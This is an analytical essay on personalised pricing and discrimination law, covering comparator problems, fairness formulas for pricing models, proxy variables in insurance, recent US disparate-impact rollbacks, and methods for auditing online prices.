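Firms have a defence that would defeat even a perfectly informed customer. Suppose a woman pays $80 for headphones and a man pays $40. The shop replies that it predicted she would accept a higher price, so the man was not in the same position, and the proper comparator is a man with the same prediction. But the shop's model sets the price from that prediction, so any such man would also see a price of $80. No comparison can then reveal worse treatment, which is much the same reason Malcolm lost.

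Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, describe a formal standard close to this defence. It compares prices only among "responders", people who buy with a discount but would not have bought without one. They add that it is often unacceptable to let a firm use such differences between groups at all.

Asking why the firm acted doesn't solve the problem, because it charged $80 on the basis of predicted willingness to pay. But we can ask what information the prediction used. In the 1980s Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool in Eastleigh that was free to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. She swam free and he paid 75p. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but in 1990 the House of Lords ruled that it had directly discriminated against Mr James. Pension age depended on sex, so it could not count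 as a relevant difference between husband and wife. By the same reasoning, a shop whose prediction uses a customer's sex should not be able to cite that prediction as a material difference between a woman and a man.

This reply fails when the model uses only other data. Zuiderveen Borgesius concludes that the bookshop does not directly discriminate against Roma customers, because it sets prices by location for profit, not for reasons related to ethnicity. Profit can't be a defence in itself, and he accepts that a sign reading "Roma pay 10% extra" would be direct discrimination. The bookshop's pricing is not direct discrimination because it is based on location, so its customers would have to claim indirect discrimination, which compares groups.

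A broader reply is to treat all customers as comparable and make the firm justify any differences in treatment. In *Chez* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed meters six metres above the ground in mainly Roma districts and at 1.7 metres elsewhere, to prevent theft, it said. The Court of Justice held that the company's customers in an urban area were in principle in a comparable situation, whichever district they lived in. The company could still cite the risk of theft as a justification, but it had to prove it. If we apply this to prices, everyone who wants the same headphones from the same shop at the same time is comparable, and the shop has to justify its use of predicted willingness to pay.

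Legislators could also settle the point. Section 23 already provides that, in a complaint about sexual orientation, it is not a material difference that one person is married and another is in a civil partnership. A similar clause could provide that predicted willingness to pay is not a material difference between two customers. This seems the cleanest solution because a firm could still point to real differences in cost, such as the extra returns from some of the headphone shop's visitors. The customer would still have to prove that the higher price was *because of* a protected characteristic. Competition lawyers make a similar choice when they decide which sales are "equivalent transactions".

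### Tinder's prices by age

When the dating app Tinder launched its paid service, Tinder Plus, in 2015, it charged American users $9.99 a month if they were under 30 and $19.99 if they were older. Any younger user with the same subscription could therefore serve as the comparator for an older one. Allan Candelore sued in California on behalf of the older users.

Tinder answered with a form of the willingness-to-pay defence, saying its market research showed that younger users had less money and needed a lower price before they would buy. The trial judge accepted this, but in *Candelore v. Tinder* (2018) a state appeals court did not. It reasoned that the Unruh Act, California's law on equal treatment by businesses, protects people as individuals, and that some people over 30 are short of money while some under 30 are not. A firm could not set prices by age based on a generalisation about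 income, even one that was true on average. The court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took Candelore's account of the facts as given. In 2025 Tinder's parent company, Match Group, recorded a $61 million charge for settling the case.

Tinder's pricing was more complicated elsewhere. For Consumers International's *A Consumer Investigation into Personalised Pricing*, 528 mystery shoppers in six countries registered with the app between May and September 2021. They recorded the price it offered them for one month of Tinder Plus, shown here in US dollars.

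| Country | Average, aged 18–29 | Average, aged 30–49 | Average, aged 50 and over | Lowest and highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | $11.17 | $17.73 | $17.32 | $4.95–$24.54 |
| United States | $11.91 | $16.96 | $15.94 | $4.99–$26.99 |
| Netherlands | $9.98 | $20.08 | $19.41 | $4.45–$25.95 |
| South Korea | $9.03 | $18.11 | $18.85 | $5.16–$22.36 |
| India | $5.03 | $9.47 | $9.73 | $4.52–$10.25 |
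| Brazil | $3.44 | $3.52 | $3.49 | $3.02–$3.61 |

Outside Brazil, people in their thirties and forties saw much higher prices than people in their twenties. The gaps between men and women, and between gay and straight users, were small enough to be due to chance. But prices also varied widely within age groups. In South Korea, six straight women aged 18–29 living in cities saw prices of $5.59, $5.59, $8.88, $8.92, $11.61 and $22.36.

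These six women are very closely matched comparators, yet the one who saw $22.36 would have no obvious discrimination claim. She has the same sex, orientation and age bracket as the woman who saw $5.59, so no protected characteristic in the data explains the difference. Consumers International suspects that Tinder used information beyond what people gave when they registered. That is possible, but a random price test or price changes during the months of testing could produce the same spread.

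European regulators dealt with Tinder without using a comparator. Consumer authorities led by those of Sweden and the Netherlands, working with the European Commission, objected that Tinder had not told users that its prices were personalised. In March 2024 the Commission announced that Tinder had agreed not to offer age-based discounts without clearly saying so in advance, to tell users when an automated system had personalised their discount, and to explain why they were getting it, for example because they had shown no interest at the standard price. Under these commitments, a European user in the Korean woman's position would learn that her price was personalised, but not that somebody just like her was paying a quarter as much.

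### Comparators in formulas

Computer scientists have turned several of these comparisons into formulas that an auditor can apply to a pricing model. The simplest changes only the protected characteristic. If p(x, a) is the price for someone with unprotected characteristics x and protected characteristic a, the model passes when p(x, a) = p(x, b) for every x, where b is a different value of the protected characteristic. Kallus and Zhou point out that a model can pass this test and still charge one group more on average, because x differs between groups.

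*Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) treats the choice of comparator as a problem of causal modelling. Holding x fixed is the standard method in discrimination testing, but some of a person's other characteristics may depend on the protected one. Someone who had been younger would probably also have had a shorter credit history. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed in 2017, allows for this. Let U stand for everything about a person that the protected characteristic does not affect. A pricing model is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with characteristics x and a, and for every price y and alternative b,

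P(p_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(p_{A←b}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here A←b means changing the protected characteristic to b and letting everything that depends on it change too. The condition is that the person would have faced the same chance of each price if they had belonged to the other group.

Suppose an app charges $9, plus $3 to anyone aged 30 or over and another $3 to anyone with a credit card. 80% of the older customers have a card, and 30% of the younger ones do. A 45-year-old woman with a card pays $15. We also assume that anyone who would have a card if they were under 30 would also have one if they were older. Her chance of having a card if she were under 30 is then 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, and her average price would be $9 + 0.375 × $3, or about $10.13.

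| Pricing formula | What she pays | If only her age changes | If her age and its effects change (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9, plus $3 for age, plus $3 for a card | $15 | $12 | $10.13 |
| $9, plus $3 for a card | $12 | $12 | $10.13 |

Removing age from the formula satisfies the simpler test, but she still pays about $1.88 more than she would if she were younger. That figure depends on an assumption nobody can check. If having a card when young were unrelated to having one later, her chance of a card would be 30% and her average price $9.90, and both assumptions fit the same records. This kind of comparison is even more contentious for race. In 2019 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that race is not a separable trait that we can change while the rest of the person stays recognisable. For a complaint about a single price, changing only the input is more practical, as long as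 the auditor remembers how little it can detect.

Individual fairness drops the protected characteristic and requires similar treatment for similar people. Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues proposed it in 2012. For prices, it means that for any two customers i and j,

|p_i − p_j| ≤ L × d(i, j),

where d measures how different the two customers are and L is how much their prices may differ for each unit of that difference. Suppose that d is the difference in what it costs to serve them, and L is 1. The headphone shop's two kinds of visitor cost it $15 apart, so its $40 price gap is $25 too large. If d is predicted willingness to pay, the same gap might pass. Dwork and colleagues knew that everything depended on d, and suggested that a regulator or civil rights organisation might supply it.

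The formula is also better at catching sudden jumps than gradual increases. If d is the difference in age and L is 50 cents a year, Tinder could not charge a 30-year-old $10 more than a 29-year-old. But it could raise the price by 50 cents for every year of age, so that a 49-year-old would pay $10 more than a 29-year-old.

The no-envy test from economics makes every other customer a comparator. *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium* (2019) defines person i as envying person j if u_i(x_j) > u_i(x_i), meaning that i would get more value from j's deal than from their own. When the phone app charges Ana and Ben $16 and Cara and Dan $8, Ana and Ben both envy Cara. Only people who wouldn't buy at either price have no reason to mind the higher one. That exception doesn't apply to ZipRecruiter, because every employer in the demand model has some chance of subscribing at any price. Only a uniform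 price would therefore satisfy no-envy there, as Dubé and Misra note.

They warn that such a price could mean fewer customers and less consumer surplus. Their own estimates suggest otherwise, at least compared with individual prices, which left employers as a group worse off and brought in no more subscribers. No-envy also puts no limit on how high the uniform price can be, a weakness they don't mention. The phone app could charge everyone $20, lose every subscriber except Ana, and still satisfy no-envy.

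No-envy can also rule out price changes over time. *Envy-free dynamic pricing schemes* (2023) compares four versions of the test, which differ in the period over which buyers compare themselves with others. If buyers compare across the whole selling period, the seller has to keep prices more or less fixed. Shorter periods give the seller more freedom to change them.

One way to relax the test is to compare only people of the same type. *Constrained Pseudo-market Equilibrium*, a paper on allocating goods under constraints, defines people as being of equal type if they face the same constraints. A pricing regulator could define types by cost or by membership of an announced group, which would permit risk-based insurance premiums and student discounts. It should not let the firm define types by predicted willingness to pay, because each customer could then be the only person of their type and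 have nobody to envy.

Another way is to compare only people who know each other. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) measures how unfair a price seems to a customer by comparing it with the average price that the customer's contacts pay. People probably discover personalised prices in a similar way. But if a shop charged everyone in one office $60 and everyone in another $80, and no one in either office had contacts in the other, the measured unfairness would be zero.

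## Decide which differences justify a different price

Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a bookshop that sets prices by location. Comparing a Roma customer with a non-Roma neighbour does little to show a disadvantage, because both pay the same high price. The disadvantage appears only when we compare Roma and non-Roma customers as groups, and its size depends on which explanations for the price difference we accept.

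Suppose a car insurer charges drivers in Group A an average of $1,000 a year and drivers in Group B $1,200. Each year, 10% of Group A drivers and 12% of Group B drivers make a claim, and the average claim costs $6,000. Expected claims therefore explain $120 of the $200 gap. The insurer also charges more to customers it predicts won't compare quotes. Group B has more of these customers, which explains another $70.

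| Explanations we accept | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|
| None | $200 |
| Expected claims | $80 |
| Expected claims and a lower tendency to shop around | $10 |

All three figures are correct. Choosing between the last two means deciding whether failing to shop around is a good reason to pay more.

### Conditional demographic parity

Conditional demographic parity means that groups pay the same average price once we hold a stated list of legitimate factors fixed. If Z is the list and A is the protected characteristic, then for every combination of factors z and any two groups a and b,

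E(p | Z = z, A = a) = E(p | Z = z, A = b).

To apply this to the insurer, an auditor would measure the price gap between Group A and Group B drivers at each level of expected claims, then average the gaps. If the list is empty, the auditor would compare the two groups' average prices.

If the list of accepted differences, Z, is long enough, almost any price gap between groups will count as justified. Suppose Z includes every input to a pricing model, and the protected characteristic isn't one of them. Everyone with the same z then pays the same price, so the model passes automatically, however much more one group pays. So the firm should not write the list itself.

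Explanations can also overlap. If drivers who rarely compare quotes also tend to claim more, shopping habits might explain $100 of the gap when the auditor considers them first, and claims might then explain only another $90. It seems best to start with the least controversial factor, which here is claims. The auditor should also look beyond averages, because an average gap of zero could mean that the insurer overcharges half of Group B by $100 and undercharges the other half by $100.

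### When a permitted variable is a proxy

A proxy is a permitted variable, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected characteristic. In 2020 the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz described proxy discrimination, roughly, as using a neutral variable that helps the firm partly because it is linked to a protected group. Nobody has to intend this. If sex predicts cost, a model that can't use sex will tend to rely on other variables that reveal it.

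Suppose male drivers cost $100 a year more to insure than female drivers. An insurer isn't allowed to use sex to set prices, so its model uses occupation instead. Its customers are all builders or nurses, and 80% of the builders and 20% of the nurses are men. Occupation itself has no effect on driving, but builders cost an average of $60 more than nurses because more of them are men, so the model charges them $60 more. A female builder therefore pays $60 more than a female nurse, even though she costs no more to insure.

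Men in this example pay $36 more than women on average. If we count occupation as a legitimate factor, the gap disappears, because male and female builders pay the same price.

An auditor can detect the proxy by adding sex to the model of costs. Builders cost the same as nurses of the same sex, so the effect of occupation falls from $60 to zero. If it fell only to $45, occupation would be a real predictor of cost but also partly a proxy for sex. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a similar method as a remedy in 2011. The firm estimates the effect of each factor with the protected characteristic in the model, then sets every price as if the customer had the average value of that characteristic. Builders and nurses would then pay the same. But the firm needs data on a characteristic it may not know and may not want to ask about.

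### Cost and risk

A difference in cost is the strongest justification for a different price. If delivering to one customer costs a shop $15 more than delivering to another, charging that customer $15 more only covers the difference. If the shop can't do that, other customers will probably pay part of the extra cost. But the firm should have to show the extra cost from its accounts rather than from a prediction, which may itself rely on proxies.

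Risk is harder because the cost usually never arises. Of every 100 drivers in Group B, 88 will make no claim this year, but they all pay more because the group's average claims cost is higher. Insurers reply that they can't know in advance who will crash. If one insurer charges everyone the same, safer drivers will leave for a rival that charges them less, and the first insurer will have to raise its price for those who stay. This is a good reason to allow some risk factors, but it doesn't settle which ones. Basing prices on a recent crash is easier to defend than basing them on sex, because the driver was involved in the crash and it can predict claims for both men and women.

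EU law bars insurers from basing premiums on sex, even when the statistics are accurate. A 2004 directive banned such premiums but let member states keep them where reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck out this exception with effect from 21 December 2012. It held that an exception with no time limit was incompatible with the directive's aim of equal treatment.

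The ruling still allowed insurers to use factors correlated with sex. The European Commission's guidelines tried to separate real risk factors from proxies for sex. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though more men drive cars that have one, because engine size itself affects risk. It is not allowed to base premiums on the driver's height or weight. This distinction is hard to enforce. The economist Stephen McDonald compared UK car insurance quotes from before and after the change and reported in 2015 that prices for young drivers had moved with the share of men in their occupation, much as in the example of the builders and nurses.

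### Price sensitivity

Firms can argue that price sensitivity is as real a difference between customers as risk. Customers who compare quotes get better deals, and a firm that can't offer them discounts may lose them. Where a protected group is poorer and more sensitive to price, pricing by sensitivity may also lower what its members pay.

Putting price sensitivity on the list would excuse the price differences people are complaining about, just as including predicted willingness to pay would rule out every individual comparator. It would also leave out the reasons some groups shop around less. Members of Group B might work longer hours, have poorer internet access, or have given up asking because other insurers turned them down.

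*Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing* (Strack and Yang, 2025) describes a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau investigation into how often Wells Fargo gave discounts to women and Black applicants. The discounts took 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points off the interest rate that matched the applicant's credit risk. Comparing applicants with the same credit risk would reveal this kind of gap between groups. But if the bank could also count "likely to go elsewhere without a discount" as a difference that justifies a different price, that might explain the whole gap.

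Some insurance regulators already restrict setting premiums by how customers respond to price rises. Maryland told insurers to stop doing this in 2014, and several other states followed. The UK's renewal rule allows it as long as new customers pay the same margins.

It is better to leave price sensitivity off the list, which makes the insurer's unexplained gap $80. The insurer could still try to justify the $70 margin, for example by showing that it pays for discounts for poorer drivers who would otherwise go uninsured. But the insurer would have to produce evidence, whereas putting price sensitivity on the list would excuse the margin without any.

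### Location

A customer's location can affect what it costs to serve them, how many rival sellers they can reach, and what a model can infer about their ethnicity. A postcode combines all of these, so it is too crude to justify a different price by itself.

In 2015 ProPublica reported that the Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's ZIP code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company said its prices reflected local costs and competition. Local costs seem unlikely to explain most of an $1,800 difference in the price of online lessons, and setting prices by local competition amounts to setting them by how sensitive customers are to price.

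A regulator can replace the postcode with the facts it is supposed to represent. Suppose living in a certain area adds $50 to a premium, but local records of theft and repair costs support only $35. The insurer has to explain the remaining $15 another way. ProPublica and Consumer Reports similarly compared car insurance premiums in Illinois with average payouts.

### If only cost counts

Suppose lawmakers accept cost and nothing else. Strack and Yang work out how a seller would respond. Their seller has no competitors and knows how much each customer costs to serve and would be willing to pay. There are two groups of customers, l and h, and those in group h tend to value the product more. Among customers who cost the same to serve, both groups must face the same distribution of prices. For every cost c and every set of prices M,

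P(p ∈ M | c, l) = P(p ∈ M | c, h).

Among customers who cost the same to serve, if 10% of one group see a price above $50, then 10% of the other group must too. This rule is stricter than conditional demographic parity with cost as the only factor, because it covers the whole range of prices and not just the average. But the seller can still choose which members of each group see the high prices.

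The seller uses this freedom to pair customers across the groups and charge both members of a pair the same price. If the groups are the same size, any pairing that includes everyone satisfies the rule. For each pair, the seller can charge the lower of the two valuations and sell to both, or charge the higher and sell to one.

In an invented example, an app costs nothing to run. The three people in the lower-value group would pay $2, $6 and $10, and the three in the higher-value group would pay $5, $12 and $20. If the app sets one price for each group, it makes the most profit by charging the lower-value group $6 and the higher-value group $12.

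| Lower-value customer would pay | Higher-value customer would pay | Price for both | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $20 | $20 | The higher-value customer |
| $6 | $5 | $5 | Both |
| $10 | $12 | $10 | Both |

The seller wants to charge $20 to the one customer who will pay it, so it must also offer that price to someone in the other group. It loses least by offering it to the person who would have paid only $2, who then goes without the app. An auditor who compared only the prices offered would find nothing wrong.

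The general solution is similar. Customers who value the product highly pay everything it is worth to them, many who value it little go without, and some in the middle keep a little surplus. Despite the rule, the seller can take at least 77% of the total gains if the higher-value group has 40% more to gain from trade than the other.

Strack and Yang also consider a stricter rule, under which transactions must match too. At any given cost, the two groups must be equally likely to buy and must pay the same distribution of prices when they do. The seller's best response is to rank each group by valuation, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on up, and charge both people in each pair the lower of their two valuations. In the example, the prices become $2, $6 and $10, and everyone buys.

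| Pricing rule | Lower-value group's surplus | Higher-value group's surplus | Profit | Customers who go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate price for each person | $0 | $0 | $55 | 0 |
| Same price distribution for both groups | $1 | $2 | $50 | 1 |
| Matching transactions as well | $0 | $19 | $36 | 0 |
| $10 for everyone, the optimal uniform price | $0 | $12 | $30 | 3 |

The stricter rule transfers money from the seller to the higher-value group and takes away the lower-value group's $1 gain. If the lower-value group would pay less because it is poorer, the rule helps richer customers and leaves poorer ones worse off. The person who would pay at most $2 buys again, but at a price of $2, which leaves them no surplus.

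Strack and Yang point out that the higher-value group isn't always the richer one. People may be willing to pay more because they have worse alternatives, perhaps because they live near only one shop, and in that case the stricter rule helps the group that needs it. As a group grows, the seller fits prices more closely to it, and its members keep less surplus. A small minority may therefore gain more per person than the majority.

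Requiring equal average surplus would not help either. A seller could satisfy that rule by charging each buyer the most they would pay, which leaves both groups with no surplus.

No real seller knows its customers this well, but Strack and Yang find a similar pattern in an example where the seller has only noisy estimates. Their model leaves out competition, which could change the results more than noisy estimates do. The pairing example still gives auditors a reason to compare who buys, as well as what prices people see.

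### The law of indirect discrimination

Courts ask whether a neutral practice puts a group at a disadvantage, and then whether the firm can justify it. They don't usually start from a fixed list of legitimate factors.

Under section 19 of Great Britain's Equality Act, a customer must identify a "provision, criterion or practice" that the firm applies to everyone, and show that it puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and that the customer suffers the same disadvantage. The firm is then liable unless it can show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". EU law similarly requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary.

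The customer doesn't have to explain why the practice disadvantages the group. The UK Supreme Court settled this in *Essop* (2017), where older and ethnic minority civil servants were less likely to pass a promotion test and nobody knew the reason. This matters for pricing models because outsiders may be able to measure a price gap long before they can find its cause.

In the insurance example, covering expected claims is a legitimate aim, and pricing by claims history is an appropriate way to do it. Pricing by postcode might not be necessary if mileage predicted claims equally well and produced a smaller gap between the groups. The $70 margin is harder to defend because its aim is extra profit. In *Heskett* (2020), an employment case, the Court of Appeal held that wanting to save money can't by itself justify indirect discrimination, though a real need to live within one's means can count.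 By the same reasoning, an insurer would need to justify the margin by more than its profitability.

The American counterpart, disparate impact, has a similar test. According to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), its 2013 housing rule made a policy with a discriminatory effect unlawful if the policy wasn't necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest, or if a less discriminatory alternative could serve that interest.

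### The retreat from disparate impact in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they can (Orrick, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*, 2026). In December the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules on discrimination by organisations that receive federal funding (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The FTC, which is now investigating personalised pricing, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry reported in August (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). It is therefore unlikely to bring a case merely because a neutral model charges one racial group more.

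The biggest change to the rules is in credit. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and said that the Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability (summarised in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). The rule took effect on 21 July. Strack and Yang's 2025 account of US lending law describes the earlier position.

A regulation can't change the Act, and since 2024 federal courts have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may disagree with the CFPB. They will have the chance to decide, because the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration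 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

Disparate impact has stronger legal support in housing, because the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in *Inclusive Communities* (2015). In January 2026 HUD (2026) proposed to remove its own disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. Kelly (2026) writes in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* that housing providers will still have to check their policies for discriminatory effects even if HUD does this. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, so a borrower whose mortgage price reflects a neutral but unjustified rule may still have a claim under it, even if the CFPB is right about the credit statute.

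Even after these changes, a firm may not charge people more because of race or deliberately choose a proxy for that purpose, because both are still disparate treatment. But federal enforcement has weakened against models that produce unintended gaps, which are the more likely problem when software chooses the variables.

States can go further than the federal government. In September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and employment (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. The association says the rule covers lenders' pricing and automated tools, and lets people rely on census figures instead of data about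 a lender's own applicants. In home lending, it says, the lender must also prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids in credit decisions. Its complaint about census figures is reasonable if they include many people who would never have applied to that lender. The rest of its argument is weaker, because a lender can use data on race to compare two pricing models and choose the one with the smaller unexplained gap, without using any applicant's race to set that person's price. The dispute is partly about whether federal law allows even that choice, and no judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it.

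## Record the whole offer each person received

An insurer that charges Group B more than Group A may also give Group B better cover. To judge whether a price gap leaves anyone worse off, we need a record of everything each person was offered, not just the advertised price.

| Part of the offer | What to record |
|---|---|
| Price | The total due after coupons, loyalty discounts and fees, and any "original" price shown beside it |
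| Credit | The interest rate, the limit and the charges for paying late |
| Insurance | What the policy covers, what it excludes and the excess |
| Refunds | The deadline, the amount returned and any charge |
| Display | Which products appeared, in what order, and which options came pre-selected |
| Circumstances | The time, shop, device and account |

Fees can make the offer with the lower listed price cost more in total. At the American grocery app Instacart, service fees add as much as 15% to an order, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). If one shopper pays $100 for groceries plus a 15% fee, and another pays $105 plus a 5% fee, the first pays $115 in total and the second pays $110.25.

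The crossed-out "original" price matters even though nobody pays it. In a 2025 test by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and its partners, every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup on Instacart for $4.99. Some saw an original price of $5.29, while others saw original prices of up to $5.59. A shopper who sees the larger discount may overestimate how good the deal is, which is one of the mistakes that can make people willing to pay more.

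Researchers call it steering when a shop shows one customer more expensive products first, as in the baby thermometer example. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (2023) models firms that guide each consumer to a different combination of quality and price, and notes that this becomes more like personalised pricing as the products become more alike. If two almost identical kettles cost £25 and £40, showing each to a different customer is much the same as charging the two customers different prices for one kettle.

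### Turn the terms into a cost

Suppose an airline offers one traveller a refundable ticket for £200 and another a non-refundable ticket for £190, and each has a 10% chance of having to cancel. The first traveller gets the £200 back one time in ten, so the ticket costs £180 on average. The second pays £190 whether or not they cancel, so the ticket with the lower price is the worse offer by £10 on average.

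The average cost of a ticket is its price minus the refund multiplied by the chance of cancelling. These two tickets cost the same when that chance is 5%. Someone with a 2% chance of cancelling would pay an average of £196 for the refundable ticket, so the cheaper one would suit them better.

To judge whether the airline made one traveller a better offer, an auditor should assume that both were equally likely to cancel. Otherwise, a difference between the travellers could be mistaken for a difference between the offers. To work out how much a particular person lost, it makes more sense to use that person's own chance of cancelling. If the airline showed both tickets to everyone, the travellers had the same offer and chose differently.

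The same method works for insurance. If a customer has a 10% chance of making one large claim, a £300 policy with a £100 excess costs £310 on average. A £280 policy with a £400 excess costs £320.

Credit limits are harder because their cost depends on what the borrower does next. Suppose someone needs £1,000 for a year. One card charges 22% and lends the full amount, which costs £220 in interest. Another charges 20% but has a limit of £500, so the borrower has to get the other £500 from a lender that charges 40%. The total interest is then £300.

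An average also leaves out how much people dislike risk. A traveller who couldn't afford to lose £190 might sensibly choose the refundable ticket even with only a 3% chance of cancelling. Some terms, such as an exclusion for flood damage, are hard to convert into a price without good data on how often the event happens. It is better to list these separately than to invent a price for them.

### Four ways to collect offers

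| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who check at the same moment | Real people get different offers | Why they differ, or how common this is among all customers |
| Automated test accounts | Whether changing one feature changes the offer | How the firm treats customers with long, complicated histories |
| Data access requests | What the firm holds about one person, and sometimes how it used this | What the firm offered everyone else |
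| Compelled company records | The inputs, the model and the offers made to all customers | Traits the firm never recorded, or offers it did not log |

Volunteers need to check prices at the same moment because dynamic pricing could otherwise explain any difference. They use real accounts with their own histories, and they can cover many shops. *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013) describes an early project in which internet users pointed researchers to suspicious products and helped extract the prices. The project found that prices varied at both well-known and obscure sites. But volunteers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference affected the price.

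With test accounts, the auditor can keep everything the same except one feature, such as the browser. If the offer consistently changes when that feature changes, and not otherwise, the feature is the cause. But a new account with a week of simulated browsing may not trigger the treatment that ten years of purchases would. A site may also recognise automated visitors and treat them differently.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK lets people ask a firm for the personal data it holds about them. If a fully automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, EU law also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how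 their data was used, and suggested it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. If the decision were about a price, such an explanation would come close to giving the customer a hypothetical comparator. But a few extra euros on a pair of headphones may not count as a significant effect, and one customer's file does not contain other people's prices. People can pool their files to compare what they were offered, as some Uber drivers have done to study their pay.

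Company records are the strongest evidence if a regulator asks for the right ones. In 2024, the FTC ordered pricing intermediaries to describe each tool, including the type of model, its features and its data inputs. According to *FTC to Study Surveillance Pricing*, firms also had to hand over any analysis of how the tools affected consumers, prices, sales or revenue. Randomised price tests would be especially valuable, since they made it possible to estimate consumer surplus at ZipRecruiter.

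The FTC's October 2026 orders require sellers to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices and pay. The agency can ask a federal court to compel a company that doesn't comply, as James (2026) explains in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. However, a description of a procedure doesn't show what each person was offered. A regulator investigating harm should also ask for a log of individual offers, with the inputs and model version behind each one. The log needs to include offers that customers refused, because sales records leave out people who didn't buy because the price was too high.

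### Test accounts with a twin

Two people who run the same search can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. A product may have sold out between the searches, or the site may be running a random test. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues dealt with this problem in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014) by running a duplicate of every experiment.

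To find out whether a site treats Safari users differently from Firefox users, an auditor sends one search from Safari and two from Firefox at the same time. Any difference between the two Firefox searches is noise. If Safari's results differ from Firefox's more often than the two Firefox searches differ from each other, the browser is affecting the results. The comparison takes many searches and gives only an overall rate, so it can't show whether a particular difference was personalisation or noise.

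Hannak and colleagues applied this method to 16 American shopping and travel sites. They recruited 300 people, with 100 each for general shops, hotels and rental cars, and had them run 20 searches on each site. A computer in Boston passed on each search and sent two identical control searches with no browsing history. On most sites, fewer than 0.5% of products had inconsistent prices, but some of the differences were large. One user saw a hotel for $633 that was listed at $565 in both control searches.

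The researchers couldn't tell what had triggered the differences for real users, so they created test accounts that varied in one respect at a time. For a week, some accounts clicked on or booked the most expensive hotel they found each night, and others did the same with the cheapest. Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered logged-in users lower hotel prices. Priceline changed its search results based on past clicks and bookings, and Home Depot showed mobile users products that cost roughly $100 more.

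Expedia and Hotels.com steered some users, chosen at random, towards more expensive hotels to test how people respond to the order of the results. Expedia confirmed the test, according to Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits*. Without the twins to compare, the steering would have looked like personalisation.

To measure steering, Hannak and colleagues gave each page of results a score based on the prices p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, from top to bottom:

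score = p₁ + p₂/log₂(2) + p₃/log₂(3) + …

The score adds up the prices on a page, counting prices further down for less, and divides that total by the highest possible total, which comes from showing the most expensive products first. Suppose a search finds hotels at $100, $200 and $300. Showing the cheapest first gives a total of about 489, and showing the most expensive first gives 563, so the cheapest-first page scores 489/563, or 0.87. If real users' pages consistently score higher than those from the control searches, the site is moving expensive products up the users' pages. Sears tended to show real users cheaper products first.

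The score does not account for quality, so a high score could mean a site has correctly learned that someone likes good hotels. The audit also left out coupons, sponsored listings, taxes and delivery charges. Its findings are too old to show how these sites work today, but a twin is still the simplest way to separate personalisation from a random price test.

### Princeton Review prices by ZIP code

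When a price depends on one known input, an auditor can try every value. ProPublica's reporters audited the Princeton Review's tutoring prices this way in 2015. After a group of Harvard students noticed that the price changed with the ZIP code, the reporters collected the prices for every U.S. ZIP code. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin describe matching 26,892 areas to census data on race, income and education.

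Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as others to face a higher price. Richer areas were also more likely to have high prices, so the reporters checked whether income might explain the difference by dividing the areas at the national median income. Asian residents were 2.2 times as likely as others to face a higher price in the poorer areas, and 1.4 times as likely in the richer ones. The results were similar without New York City, where everyone got the highest price.

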